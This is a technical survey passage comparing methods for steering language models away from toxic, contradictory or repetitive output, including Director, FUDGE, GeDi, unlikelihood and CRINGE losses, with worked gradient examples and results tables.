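An earlier experiment suggests that training a shared core on labels isn't enough by itself. *Am I Me or You?* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2021) studied chatbots that sometimes took on the identity of the character they were talking to in a fantasy role-playing game. One remedy it tested was to train a dialogue model to identify the speaker as well as write replies, in the hope of improving its internal representations. In one version, human annotators found mistaken identity in 10.0% of the model's utterances, compared with 6.5% and 7.4% for two models without the extra task. The speaker classifier played no part in choosing tokens. Director has a different task and classifier, so the comparison is loose, but the result fits the view that much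 of the benefit comes from using the second head during generation.

### Only one token at each position has a label

A labelled sequence provides evidence only about the tokens in it, not about the alternatives. If "You are worthless" is labelled "undesirable", the label applies to "worthless" after "You are", but it doesn't show whether "late" or "kind" would be undesirable there. Arora explains that the classification loss therefore applies only to the sigmoid for the token that came next.

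The language-modelling head doesn't have this problem because its softmax links all the logits, so every position in a text trains the outputs for the entire vocabulary. In the classifier head, each position trains only one of tens of thousands of outputs. The outputs for "late" and "kind" are trained only where those words occur in labelled text. A token that never occurs there keeps its arbitrary starting weights, and its ratings may shift unpredictably as training changes the core. The program still multiplies by those ratings during generation.

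Arora and colleagues tested a remedy that they call explicit label normalisation. At each labelled position, it adds a third loss that pulls the outputs for all the other tokens towards 0.5:

δ × average of (*q* − 0.5)² over every token except the one in the text

The coefficient δ was 0.5 in the toxicity experiment and 1 in the experiments on contradiction and repetition. A rating of 0.5 means there is no evidence either way. If every candidate has that rating, the shared factor cancels when the program rescales, leaving the language model's probabilities unchanged.

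The adjustment improved most of their results, but a token rated 0.5 is still at a disadvantage against one with a good rating. Suppose the language model gives two tokens equal probability, and the classifier rates one at 0.9 and the other at 0.5. The program then picks the first almost twice as often. If it raises the ratings to the fifth power, as Arora and colleagues did for toxicity, it picks the first about 19 times as often. Words that are merely absent from the labelled data can therefore be picked less often than words that annotators happened to see in harmless messages.

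### Combining the heads to choose a token

The full decoding rule has an exponent on the classifier's rating:

P(token) = P_LM(token) × P_class(desirable | token)^γ / Z

Z is the sum of the products over the whole vocabulary, so that the results add up to one. The exponent is the decoding weight, which a developer can change at any time without retraining. The Director paper also uses γ for this weight. When the weight is zero, the classifier has no effect.

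Suppose only three tokens can follow "You are". The language-modelling head gives "worthless" a probability of 0.5, "late" 0.3 and "kind" 0.2. The classifier head's ratings for them are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. With a decoding weight of 1, the products are 0.05, 0.24 and 0.18. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.47, gives the second row below. With a weight of 5, the ratings become 0.00001, 0.328 and 0.590 before the multiplication.

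| Decoding weight | "worthless" | "late" | "kind" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

At a weight of 1, random sampling in proportion to the token probabilities would still produce "worthless" about one time in nine. At a weight of 5, it would do so about once in 43,000 attempts. The higher weight also reverses the order of the two acceptable words. The language model gave "late" one and a half times the probability of "kind", while the classifier scored "kind" slightly higher. Raised to the fifth power, the classifier's small difference becomes a factor of 1.8, which outweighs the language model's factor of 1.5. In this example the order reverses at a weight of about 3.4, well after "worthless" has become rare.

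A high decoding weight therefore removes bad tokens but also favours whichever acceptable words the classifier rates highest, even though the difference between ratings of 0.8 and 0.9 may only reflect noise in the labels. Over a long reply, many of these small shifts could make the wording noticeably less natural or less specific.

Only an exponent of 1 on the classifier's probability follows from Bayes' rule. Yang and Klein note that a developer could strengthen their classifier's influence by scaling its output, but they decline to do so because it departs from the derivation. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) instead uses exponents above 1 to steer its language model harder. This can be reasonable when the classifier is too cautious. For instance, label normalisation deliberately moves ratings towards 0.5, and a higher exponent undoes some of that effect. The exponent is then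 a practical correction, and its size has to be found by testing.

### The cost of a separate classifier

Most earlier methods used two models, one to generate text and another to score it. The simplest is reranking, in which the language model generates several complete replies and the program returns the one that a classifier scores highest. The candidates usually come from beam search, which extends several high-probability partial texts in parallel. Shuster and colleagues point out that these candidates tend to resemble each other, so there may be no good reply among them.

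Yang and Klein's method, FUDGE, steers the text as the model generates it. At each step, the program appends each of the 200 most probable next tokens to the text so far, runs the classifier on each version, and multiplies the classifier's rating by the token's probability. This is the same calculation as Director's with a decoding weight of 1, but it requires one run of the classifier per candidate. Yang and Klein limited the extra computation by using classifiers much smaller than the language model.

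Shuster and colleagues designed PACER as a compromise that needs less compute. It rates only the ten or so most probable tokens, and only at a small share of positions, such as 5%. It then reranks the complete replies.

GeDi avoids separate runs for each candidate by using a second language model as the classifier. This guide model has learned to write both desirable and undesirable text, depending on a control token at the start. At each step it makes two predictions, one with each control token. If *A* is the probability of the text so far plus a candidate under the "desirable" token and *B* is its probability under the "undesirable" one, and both kinds of text are equally common, then Bayes' rule gives

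P(desirable | text and candidate) = A / (A + B)

If the text so far is equally probable under both control tokens, and the guide gives "worthless" a probability of 0.01 with the first and 0.09 with the second, the word's rating is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.09), or 0.1. The guide needs only two predictions to rate every token in the vocabulary, whereas an ordinary classifier would need 20,000 runs or more. Krause and colleagues also trained the guide with a joint loss that includes a classification loss, because language models trained only to predict text tend to be poor classifiers.

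The methods differ in how many tokens a second model has to process. For a reply of 50 tokens with ten candidates at each step, a classifier that starts from the beginning of the reply for every candidate would process 12,750 tokens. As *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) explains, a classifier that works strictly from left to right can store its results for earlier tokens and process only the new one. This reduces the total to 500, and is how an efficient version of FUDGE works. GeDi processes about 100 tokens. Director has no second model, and its core already processes each token to predict the next one, so the only extra computation is the classifier head.

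Reranking ten finished 50-token replies also involves 500 tokens, but the classifier can process them all in parallel. With FUDGE, generation pauses at each of the 50 steps until the classifier has run. This helps explain the times Arora and colleagues measured. They used a language model of 400 million parameters and, where needed, a separate classifier of 300 million. FUDGE and PACER each rated ten candidates per step.

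| Method | Toxicity test, seconds per example | Contradiction test, seconds per example |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.228 | 0.195 |
| Reranking | 0.247 | 0.203 |
| FUDGE | 1.988 | 7.347 |
| PACER | 3.726 | 7.561 |
| Director | 0.316 | 0.190 |
| Director with label normalisation | 0.286 | 0.238 |

FUDGE and PACER took between about 9 and 39 times as long as the language model alone. These gaps are far too large to be measurement error, but the small differences in the table mean little. In the contradiction column, Director appears faster than the language model alone, which cannot be right because the language model does strictly less work per token. A variant with a frozen core, which has exactly the same layers as Director, took 0.523 seconds in the toxicity test. Time per example also depends on the length of the replies, which could account for some of the variation.

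Arora and colleagues describe PACER as a faster variant of FUDGE, yet in their toxicity test it took nearly twice as long. They may have rated candidates at every position instead of at a small sample of positions, in which case PACER would perform all of FUDGE's computation and then rerank as well.

They did not time GeDi. Arora's thesis lists it among the methods that Director outperforms in both quality and efficiency, but none of the tables comparing Director with other methods include it. Krause and colleagues report that GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, takes 0.060 seconds per token alone and 0.095 seconds when GeDi steers it with a 345-million-parameter guide. GeDi therefore adds 58% to the generation time, which is much closer to what Director adds than to what FUDGE adds, so a comparison with GeDi would matter most for Director's claim to efficiency.

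Reranking was about as fast as Director, so speed is no reason to prefer Director. But reranking needs memory for a second model and can only choose between finished replies. Director also reduced unsafe replies considerably more than reranking did in the toxicity test.

Rating all the candidates at once has since become more common. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of methods that learn from rewards, names querying a classifier for each candidate as a main reason for slow generation, and lists two newer methods that need only one query per step. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) observes that needing one run per candidate also forces developers to limit the number of candidates. If the ten most probable tokens are all bad, a method that rates only those ten must still pick one of them, while Director can choose a less probable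 token. *SyRuP* (2026), by contrast, deliberately considers only tokens that are already plausible under the language model, to keep the text fluent. It adds a learned score to each candidate's logit so that the model follows its instructions more closely.

### The objection to changing the architecture

Adolphs and colleagues object that Director requires a change to the network, which makes it harder to apply to existing models and software. A developer has to add an output layer, retrain the core, and replace the standard procedure for choosing tokens with one that combines two heads. FUDGE is more flexible because it needs only the language model's output probabilities. The same FUDGE classifier can steer any model with the same vocabulary, while Director's classifier works only with its own core. A developer can also combine several FUDGE classifiers by adding their log-probabilities.

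The separate head lets developers adjust the strength of the correction after training and inspect the head's rating for each token. This adjustability is also a safety weakness, because anyone with a copy of the model can set the decoding weight to zero and use the language-modelling head alone.

Some recent methods use an extra head without retraining the original model. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a safety head on a frozen language model. The program samples several possible continuations in short chunks and drops those with the highest risk scores before extending the rest. It therefore has to generate text that it then discards.

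Adolphs and colleagues tested a more economical version of Director in which the two heads share their weights. The classifier takes the language-modelling head's logit *s* for each token, multiplies it by one number, adds another, and applies the sigmoid:

P_class(desirable | token) = sigmoid(*a* × *s* + *b*)

The numbers *a* and *b* are the same for all tokens, so the change adds two parameters to the model instead of tens of millions. It also makes the classifier much less independent of the language model. As long as *a* is positive, a token with a higher logit gets both a higher probability and a higher rating. The classifier can no longer rate "worthless" at 0.1 and "kind" at 0.9 while the language model prefers "worthless". Multiplying each token's probability by its rating can widen or narrow the gaps between tokens but can't change their order, so a program that always picks the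 top token would make the same choice without the classifier.

Any improvement in the order of the tokens must then come from training. An undesirable label lowers the logit that both heads use, so "worthless" becomes less likely in the language model itself. In Adolphs and colleagues' tests, this version came within about two percentage points of the full Director on toxicity and contradiction, and did slightly better on the FITS conversations. Training the existing logits on the labels thus gave most of the benefit in these tests without a separate layer of weights.

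## Penalising undesirable tokens within the language-modelling loss

Several methods use the labels to add a penalty to the loss for each undesirable token in the training text. They keep the standard network, with no classifier head, and the standard way of choosing tokens. The penalties differ in how strongly they lower the probability of a token that is already unlikely under the model, and in which other tokens gain the lost probability.

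### Gradient ascent on undesirable text

The simplest penalty is the language-modelling loss with its sign reversed. If *p* is the probability of an undesirable token, training minimises log *p* instead of −log *p*, so the token becomes less likely. Researchers call this gradient ascent because each step increases the usual loss. Most of the evidence about it comes from unlearning, the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model.

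*Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) recommends gradient ascent for developers who have examples of harmful output but no examples of what the model should write instead. Gradient ascent takes about as much compute as fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. The paper also argues that large language models have enough spare capacity to tolerate gradient ascent, even though it would disrupt a small classifier.

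Later experiments make that last argument look too optimistic. Log *p* has no lower bound. It is −4.6 when *p* is 0.01 and −9.2 when *p* is 0.0001, and every further hundredfold drop lowers it by another 4.6. Training can therefore always reduce the loss by making an undesirable token less likely, even when its probability is already negligible. As *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out, it can do this either by lowering the token's own logit or by raising the logits of other tokens. Adding the loss on ordinary text doesn't give the total a lower bound, because that loss can't fall below zero while the loss on undesirable tokens can fall indefinitely.

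Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tested gradient ascent alone on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model has to forget the biographies of some of 200 fictitious authors. The model's performance on other tasks quickly dropped to zero. Forgetting improved briefly, then got worse too, and the model ended up writing gibberish. The researchers attribute this to the size of the steps, because gradient ascent keeps making large updates against a token whose probability is already close to zero, so the logits keep moving at a constant rate. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, report a similar collapse within tens of steps.

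The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose compares the model with a frozen copy of itself. If *r* is the probability of the undesirable text divided by its probability under the copy, the loss is

(2/β) × log(1 + *r*^β)

where β is a setting that the developer chooses. This loss can't fall below zero. Its push is that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β). With β set to 1, the multiplier is 1 at the start of training and about 0.02 once the text has become a hundred times less likely. With this loss, combined with ordinary training on the text to be kept, a model could forget half of the TOFU data with reasonable results, whereas earlier methods struggled with a tenth.

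A penalty that fades as a token becomes less likely may also stop suppressing it too early. Yin and colleagues tested fourteen unlearning methods on TOFU and found that further training on twenty of the forgotten examples brought back much of the rest. They attribute this partly to the fading penalty, although methods without it had the same weakness.

### The unlikelihood loss

The unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − *p*), also has a lower bound of zero and pushes *p* down less as *p* approaches zero. Reducing *p* from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the loss by only 0.01. Welleck and colleagues designed two forms of it, both to reduce repetition.

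The token-level form adds a penalty at every position of an ordinary training text:

L = −log P(next token) − α × Σ log(1 − P(*c*))

The sum runs over a set of unwanted tokens *c*, and α is the training weight. Welleck and colleagues used every earlier token in the passage as an unwanted token, except any that match the correct next token. If the text is "the cat sat on the mat", the penalty at the last position applies to "the", "cat", "sat" and "on". This discourages wrong repeats and also very common words, which are likely to have occurred already.

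However, the contexts in this form all come from human writing, while repetition builds up in the model's own. The sequence-level form therefore works on generated text:

1. Take the first 50 tokens of a training passage.
2. Have the model continue for 100 tokens, choosing the most probable token each time.
3. Mark each token that belongs to a run of tokens already used earlier.
4. Apply the unlikelihood loss to the marked tokens.

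Fine-tuning took only 1,500 updates. About half used this procedure, and the rest used the loss from the model's earlier training. The table gives results on held-out Wikipedia text when the model always chose its most probable token.

| Training | Repeated four-token runs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 25.64 |
| Token-level penalty | 28.3% | 26.91 |
| Ordinary, then sequence-level penalty | 13.7% | 25.42 |
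| Token-level, then sequence-level penalty | 5.8% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | – |

The sequence-level penalty reduced repetition more than the token-level one and did not raise perplexity. This makes sense because the sequence-level penalty applies only to repetition that the model has generated, while the token-level penalty applies to nearly every earlier word. Crowdworkers preferred the model trained with both penalties to the ordinary model in 82% of comparisons.

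With labelled data, a developer applies the language-modelling loss to desirable sequences and the unlikelihood loss to each token of undesirable ones. The token-level form uses ordinary text, where the correct next token is known at every position, but an undesirable reply doesn't show what the model should have written.

### The CRINGE loss

Earlier in 2022, *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) had replaced the unlikelihood loss with one that compares the logits of recently used tokens with the logit of the correct next token. The loss is large when a recent token's logit is close to or above the correct token's, and small when it is well below. It nearly eliminated repeated four-token runs, but perplexity on 50-token passages rose from 26 to 64. Like the token-level unlikelihood loss, it can be computed only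 when the correct next token is known.

Adolphs and colleagues adapted the comparison to labelled sequences by letting the model supply the missing token. For each token in an undesirable sequence, the CRINGE loss works as follows:

1. Compute the logits for the next token.
2. Take the *k* tokens with the highest logits, leaving out the undesirable one.
3. Choose one of them at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities.
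4. With s⁻ as the logit of the undesirable token and s⁺ as the logit of the chosen one, compute log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two logits are equal, about 5 when the undesirable one is higher by 5, and 0.007 when it is lower by 5. Adolphs and colleagues describe the model as an "approximate oracle" for the alternative. This is reasonable for a model that has already learned to write fluently, since most of its top predictions will at least be grammatical, but it is less safe to assume that they will be inoffensive or consistent.

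### The gradients compared on one example

A logit's gradient measures how fast the loss rises as the logit rises. Training lowers logits with a positive gradient and raises those with a negative one.

Let *p* be the probability of the undesirable token and *p*ⱼ that of some other token *j*. Because of the softmax, *p* rises at the rate *p*(1 − *p*) as the undesirable token's own logit rises, and falls at the rate *p* × *p*ⱼ as the logit of token *j* rises. The gradient of the penalty then follows from the chain rule.

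- For gradient ascent the loss is log *p*, so both rates are multiplied by 1/*p*. The gradient is 1 − *p* on the undesirable token and −*p*ⱼ on each other token.
- For unlikelihood the loss is −log(1 − *p*), so the multiplier is 1/(1 − *p*). The gradient is *p* on the undesirable token and −*p* × *p*ⱼ / (1 − *p*) on each other token.
- For CRINGE, with *p*⁺ as the probability of the contrasting token, the gradient is *p* / (*p* + *p*⁺) on the undesirable token and the same with a minus sign on the contrasting one. It is zero on all the rest.

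Suppose that four words can follow "You are", that the training text continues with "worthless", and that its label is undesirable.

| Token | Probability | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | CRINGE, contrasting with "pathetic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| worthless | 0.60 | +0.40 | +0.60 | +0.67 |
| pathetic | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.45 | −0.67 |
| late | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0 |
| kind | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0 |

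The unlikelihood gradients equal the gradient-ascent gradients multiplied by *p* / (1 − *p*), which is 1.5 here, so the two methods push the logits in the same direction and differ only in strength. When *p* is 0.01, the gradient on the undesirable token is 0.99 for gradient ascent and 0.01 for unlikelihood. When *p* is 0.99, these values are swapped. Gradient ascent has its largest gradients on tokens that are already improbable, which is why it diverges and unlikelihood doesn't.

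CRINGE looks much more selective than unlikelihood in the table because only one draw of the contrasting token is shown. With *k* set to 3, the method picks "pathetic" 75% of the time, "late" 20% and "kind" 5%. Averaged over these draws, its gradients are +0.72 for "worthless" and −0.50, −0.18 and −0.05 for the other words, which is close to the pattern for unlikelihood. Unlike CRINGE, unlikelihood also raises the logits of tokens outside the top *k*, and Jiang and colleagues criticise it for promoting irrelevant tokens. But it raises each one in proportion to its probability, so the effect should be small unless the model spreads a lot of probability over many unlikely words.

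### When the likeliest alternative is also bad

In the example, both penalties shift probability mainly to another insult. Suppose a single training step subtracts the gradients in the table from the logits. With unlikelihood, the probability of "worthless" falls from 0.60 to 0.36, while that of "pathetic" rises from 0.30 to 0.52. With CRINGE, "worthless" falls to 0.31 and "pathetic" rises to 0.59. The combined probability of the two insults goes from 0.90 to 0.88 with unlikelihood and stays at 0.90 with CRINGE.

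Neither loss penalises the switch to "pathetic", because only "worthless" is labelled. The correction has to come from other data, such as an example in which "pathetic" is labelled undesirable. Adolphs and colleagues' loop of generating, labelling and retraining helps because a model that has switched to "pathetic" will generate it, and a classifier can then label it. A larger *k* would give CRINGE more chances to contrast "worthless" with an acceptable word, but CRINGE would still choose the most probable alternative most often.

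Labelling both insults at the same position doesn't fully solve the problem for unlikelihood. Each penalty pushes up every token except its own target, including the target of the other penalty. For two undesirable tokens *a* and *b*, the gradient on the logit of *a* is

*p*ₐ × (1 − *p*ᵦ / (1 − *p*ᵦ))

This becomes negative when *p*ᵦ exceeds 0.5. If "worthless" has probability 0.6 and "pathetic" has probability 0.3, the gradient on the logit of "pathetic" is −0.15, so training raises that logit even though the token is labelled undesirable. Jiang and colleagues identify this as a weakness of the token-level form for repetition, which penalises many tokens at once. The effect is temporary, because training lowers the logit of "pathetic" as intended once the probability of "worthless" drops below 0.5.

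Adolphs and colleagues also tested SCONES, a method Stahlberg and Kumar introduced in 2022 that replaces the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each token. Because the tokens no longer compete, penalising an undesirable token lowers its score without raising any other. A further term lowers the scores of all tokens that have no label at that position, so developers have to set separate weights for the unlabelled and the undesirable tokens.

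### Does unlikelihood make training unstable?

Two papers argue that unlikelihood training can make gradients explode. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, train models on correct maths solutions with the language-modelling loss and on wrong ones with unlikelihood. The gradients on the other tokens contain the factor *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the penalised token. This factor is 99 when *p* is 0.99 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 1, so they conclude that the gradients explode. Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, also warn of "gradient explosions" on tokens the model is almost certain of.

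The loss grows without limit as *p* approaches 1, from 4.6 at 0.99 to 13.8 at 0.999999, but the gradients on the logits do not. When *p* is 0.99, the factor of 99 multiplies the probabilities of the other tokens, which add up to only 0.01. Their gradients therefore total 0.99 in size, the same as the gradient on the undesirable token. No logit's gradient can exceed *p*, so all of them stay below 1, as they do with the ordinary language-modelling loss. The appendix to *Negative Self-Distillation* derives the same result for the undesirable token, which contradicts the paper's references to exploding gradients.

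Unlikelihood can still damage a model in less dramatic ways. As with the insult in which every word was labelled bad, the penalty falls mainly on predictable, harmless tokens. In a wrong maths solution, these are mostly punctuation, word endings and numbers copied from the line above. When a token has a probability of 0.99, the language-modelling loss pushes it up with a gradient of only 0.01 in size, whereas unlikelihood pushes it down with a gradient of 0.99.

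Mu and colleagues' choice of data makes this worse. They picked the 50,000 wrong solutions with the lowest perplexity, those in which the model was most confident throughout, and penalised every token. Nearly every token then receives close to the maximum push, which would explain why they needed a training weight as low as 0.0001, even without exploding gradients. On AIME 2024, a US high-school mathematics competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 35.4% with this weight, 26.7% with 0.0003 and 30.2% with 0.0005. Accuracy was therefore sensitive to the weight but did not fall steadily as the weight increased.

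In this experiment, the penalty did not improve results enough to justify its risk. Across six benchmarks, the model averaged 26.2% when trained without the wrong solutions and 25.6% when trained with them. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the averages were 28.4% and 29.0%, respectively. Ordinary fine-tuning had scored 20.2% before that stage, and nearly all of the improvement over it came from a better choice of correct solutions.

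Limiting each logit's gradient also doesn't limit how far the whole network moves. All tokens share the same weights, so thousands of small pushes in a similar direction can add up to a large change. The penalty sets no target for the resulting probabilities, so it doesn't stop this drift. A separate numerical problem occurs if the software rounds *p* up to 1, because it then has to take the logarithm of zero. Developers can prevent this by capping *p* slightly below 1.

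### Choosing which tokens to penalise

Pei and colleagues address the problem of harmless tokens by estimating which tokens in a solution belong to a mistake. Their method needs no correct answers:

1. The model writes a solution to a maths problem.
2. It then writes an instruction meant to provoke an error, for example to act as a careless student who skips a particular check.
3. A frozen copy of the model computes the probability of each token in the solution twice, with and without that instruction.
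4. Training penalises only the tokens that the instruction makes more likely, in proportion to the increase, *G*.

A full stop is about equally likely either way, so its *G* is close to zero. As a further precaution, Pei and colleagues pass the unlikelihood loss through a sigmoid, which turns the penalty into *G* / (2 − *p*). This stays between *G*/2 and *G*. Its gradient on the undesirable token is

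*G* × *p*(1 − *p*) / (2 − *p*)²

Ignoring *G*, the gradient is 0.12 when *p* is 0.6 and 0.01 when *p* is 0.99, compared with 0.6 and 0.99 for plain unlikelihood. It peaks at 0.125 when *p* is two thirds. The third part of the method is a term that grows as the model's probabilities fall below those of the frozen copy. It is usually called a KL term because it estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

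Pei and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3, an open language model, and tested them on seven maths benchmarks. In the mode where Qwen3 answers without first reasoning at length, their method raised the average score by 2.3 percentage points with 1.7 billion parameters, 7.5 with 4 billion and 6.0 with 8 billion. The best competing method at each size gained between 1.1 and 1.9 points. With reasoning switched on, the 4-billion-parameter model started from a much higher score and gained 3.0 points, more than half of it from a single benchmark.

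It is less clear that the models improved by learning to avoid particular flaws. When Pei and colleagues replaced the careless-student instruction with an irrelevant Wikipedia passage, the method remained competitive. The trained 4-billion-parameter model also used words that signal checking, such as "Wait", 7.5 times per answer instead of 3.6. Some of the gain may therefore come from a general habit of checking, which the long-reasoning mode already encourages.

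When Pei and colleagues removed the KL term but kept the bounded penalty, the model's probabilities swung sharply away from those of the frozen copy and training collapsed after about 120 steps. Bounding the penalty was therefore not enough to stabilise training, and keeping the model near its starting point mattered more.

The bounded penalty also suits errors in maths solutions better than repetition, because it nearly ignores an undesirable token once the model is almost certain of it. In a maths solution such a token is usually harmless, but a model caught in a loop can become almost certain of the word it keeps repeating. Plain unlikelihood pushes hardest against such repeated words.

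### Forbidding an answer without supplying another

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) directly test where the lost probability goes. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, they asked language models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which a good answer would be a city other than Madrid. In 37% to 71% of cases, the models gave the same answer as they did to the question without "not".

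They then trained Gemma 3-12B, an open model, on about 15,000 pairs of ordinary and negated questions, using several methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning used the language-modelling loss to teach a specific alternative, borrowed from another question of the same type.
- Unlikelihood penalised the original answer and named no alternative.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained the model to favour the borrowed answer over the original one.
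- Yoon and colleagues' own method, ALiT, took the change that "not" already made to the model's logits and amplified it until another answer clearly beat the original. The model then learned to match the resulting probabilities.

All four methods included a strong KL term that preserved the model's answers to the ordinary questions. Unlikelihood had a training weight of 0.01. The table shows results on new questions from the dataset used for training. "Right category" is the share of changed answers that were still of the right kind, such as a city. Diversity is the share of answers other than the most common one in each category. General ability is an average over four standard benchmarks.

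| Method | Answer changed | Right category | Diversity | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 58.1% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 78.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8% | 100.0% | 8.0% | 77.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 99.95% | 54.0% | 75.2% | 78.0% |
| DPO | 100.0% | 42.8% | 73.6% | 77.4% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 99.9% | 86.5% | 77.7% |

Unlikelihood training removed the forbidden answer almost completely, but nearly half of the replacements were in the wrong category. On five other datasets, 57.7% of the changed answers were in the right category. The model's general ability hardly changed, which shows that unlikelihood training need not severely damage a model when the penalty has a small weight and a KL term limits changes to the rest of the model's behaviour. The damage was confined to the negated questions, where the penalty ruled out one answer but did not specify which other answer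 to give.

Giving the model an alternative answer did not reliably solve the problem. Supervised fine-tuning kept the category but taught the model to repeat the same few answers. DPO had a preferred answer for every question, yet it preserved the category even less often than unlikelihood. Its loss depends on the gap in likelihood between the two answers, so training can reduce the loss by making the original answer very unlikely without making the preferred one likely. ALiT did best overall because its target covers the whole vocabulary and stays close to what the model would have said anyway.

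Yoon and colleagues did not test CRINGE. Before training, nearly all of the model's changed answers were in the right category, so its top predictions would often have included a suitable contrasting token. CRINGE might therefore have kept more answers in the right category than unlikelihood did.

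## What the comparisons on toxicity, contradiction and repetition found

Most of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from two 2022 papers. Arora and colleagues compared Director with methods that steer a language model using a separate classifier. Adolphs and colleagues later compared CRINGE with Director, unlikelihood and several other methods on largely the same tests. The models had roughly 400 million to 3 billion parameters and were weak by 2026 standards, so their scores are mainly useful for comparing the methods.

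### The three measures

The acceptable-output rate is the share of a model's replies that a classifier labels as safe or free of contradiction. In the toxicity test, the models replied to offensive comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The original language model was trained on Reddit conversations and tended to reply abusively. In the contradiction test, the models continued conversations from DECODE. Arora and colleagues call their evaluation classifiers independent because they are separate networks from the models under test. However, these classifiers were trained on the same labelled datasets as Director's classifier head, so errors in those labels could cause errors in both.

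Generation F1 is a rough check that a model can still hold an ordinary conversation. It comes from ConvAI2, a chatbot competition whose dataset contains conversations between crowdworkers who played assigned characters and got to know each other. A program compares the model's reply with what the person actually said at that point. Precision is the share of the model's words that also occur in the person's reply, recall is the share of the person's words that occur in the model's, and

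F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the person wrote "I usually spend weekends hiking" and the model wrote "I love hiking with my dog". The two replies share two words, so precision is 2/6, recall is 2/5 and F1 is 0.36. "We go camping most summers" would be just as good a reply, but its F1 is zero because it shares no words with the person's.

Scores on ConvAI2 are therefore low for every model, and a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better conversation. Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, report that a bot could beat every entrant's F1 by always replying "i am you to do and your is like", a string of common words. It scored 0.205 on the validation data, compared with 0.191 for the winner of the competition's automatic round. The models tested by Arora and colleagues and by Adolphs and colleagues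 scored no higher than 0.19 on the same data. Although a large drop in F1 would suggest a problem, a stable F1 is therefore weak evidence that a model's replies are still as good as before.

Arora and colleagues devised the third measure, Repeat Score@5, for their repetition test. If *r*ₙ is the number of repeated runs of *n* tokens in a model's output, including runs copied from the prompt, then

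Repeat Score@5 = *r*₁ × log₂( (2*r*₁ + 4*r*₂ + 8*r*₃ + 16*r*₄ + 32*r*₅) / (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + *r*₄ + *r*₅) )

Ten scattered repeated words give a score of 10. If the ten words form one phrase that the model copies exactly, they also contain nine repeated pairs, eight triples and seven groups of four, and the score rises to 34. Arora and colleagues interpret the score as the equivalent number of repeated tokens, but it can exceed the length of the text. It also tends to be lower for short outputs, which have less room for repeats.

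### Replies to toxic messages

The table shows Arora and colleagues' results on test prompts, and the F1 scores come from the ConvAI2 validation data. The last column shows results from repeating the toxicity test with a 3-billion-parameter language model.

| Method | Toxic prompts: acceptable | F1 | Contradiction: acceptable | F1 | Toxic prompts, 3 billion parameters: acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
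| Language model alone | 60.7% | 0.159 | 77.0% | 0.171 | 56.1% |
| Reranking | 74.6% | 0.153 | 87.0% | 0.171 | 66.6% |
| FUDGE | 62.8% | 0.154 | 88.0% | 0.163 | 59.8% |
| PACER | 73.1% | 0.155 | 91.5% | 0.177 | 71.4% |
| Director | 90.3% | 0.156 | 92.1% | 0.171 | 86.2% |
| Director with label normalisation | 93.3% | 0.158 | 94.2% | 0.173 | – |

On toxic prompts, Director removed about three quarters of the unacceptable replies, far more than any other method. The reranker had an advantage in this test, because Arora and colleagues used the same classifier to choose its replies and to evaluate them. It should therefore have picked a reply the classifier accepted whenever its candidates included one. It still failed on a quarter of the prompts, which suggests that the language model often generated no acceptable candidate.

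The larger language model produced somewhat more unsafe replies than the smaller one before any correction. Director improved both models by almost the same amount, using settings chosen for the smaller one. The larger model's F1 again hardly changed (0.156 before and 0.155 after).

Arora and colleagues also had people compare Director with the original language model on 150 test prompts. The raters judged 107 of Director's replies safe, compared with 54 of the original model's. They preferred Director's reply 67 times and the original model's 17 times, with 66 ties. This is the best evidence in either paper that Director makes replies safer, because it doesn't depend on a classifier.

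The human ratings also suggest that the classifier was too lenient. People considered 29% of Director's replies unsafe, about three times the rate in the table. A sample of 150 has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, which is too small to explain the difference. By the human ratings, Director removed a little over half of the unsafe replies instead of three quarters.

Director's safe replies were not always good. It often apologised or tried to calm the other person, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that its replies could be generic or off topic, though they suggest this may be a sensible way to respond to abuse. Some replies made no sense. When someone wrote that they were giving up editing Wikipedia and that the recipient was unfit to be an administrator, Director's reply began "Thank you for the offer". Generation F1 doesn't reflect these problems, because it measures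 replies to friendly conversation, not toxic prompts. The human preferences do cover replies to toxic prompts, but many people would prefer almost any polite reply over an insulting one.

### Contradictions

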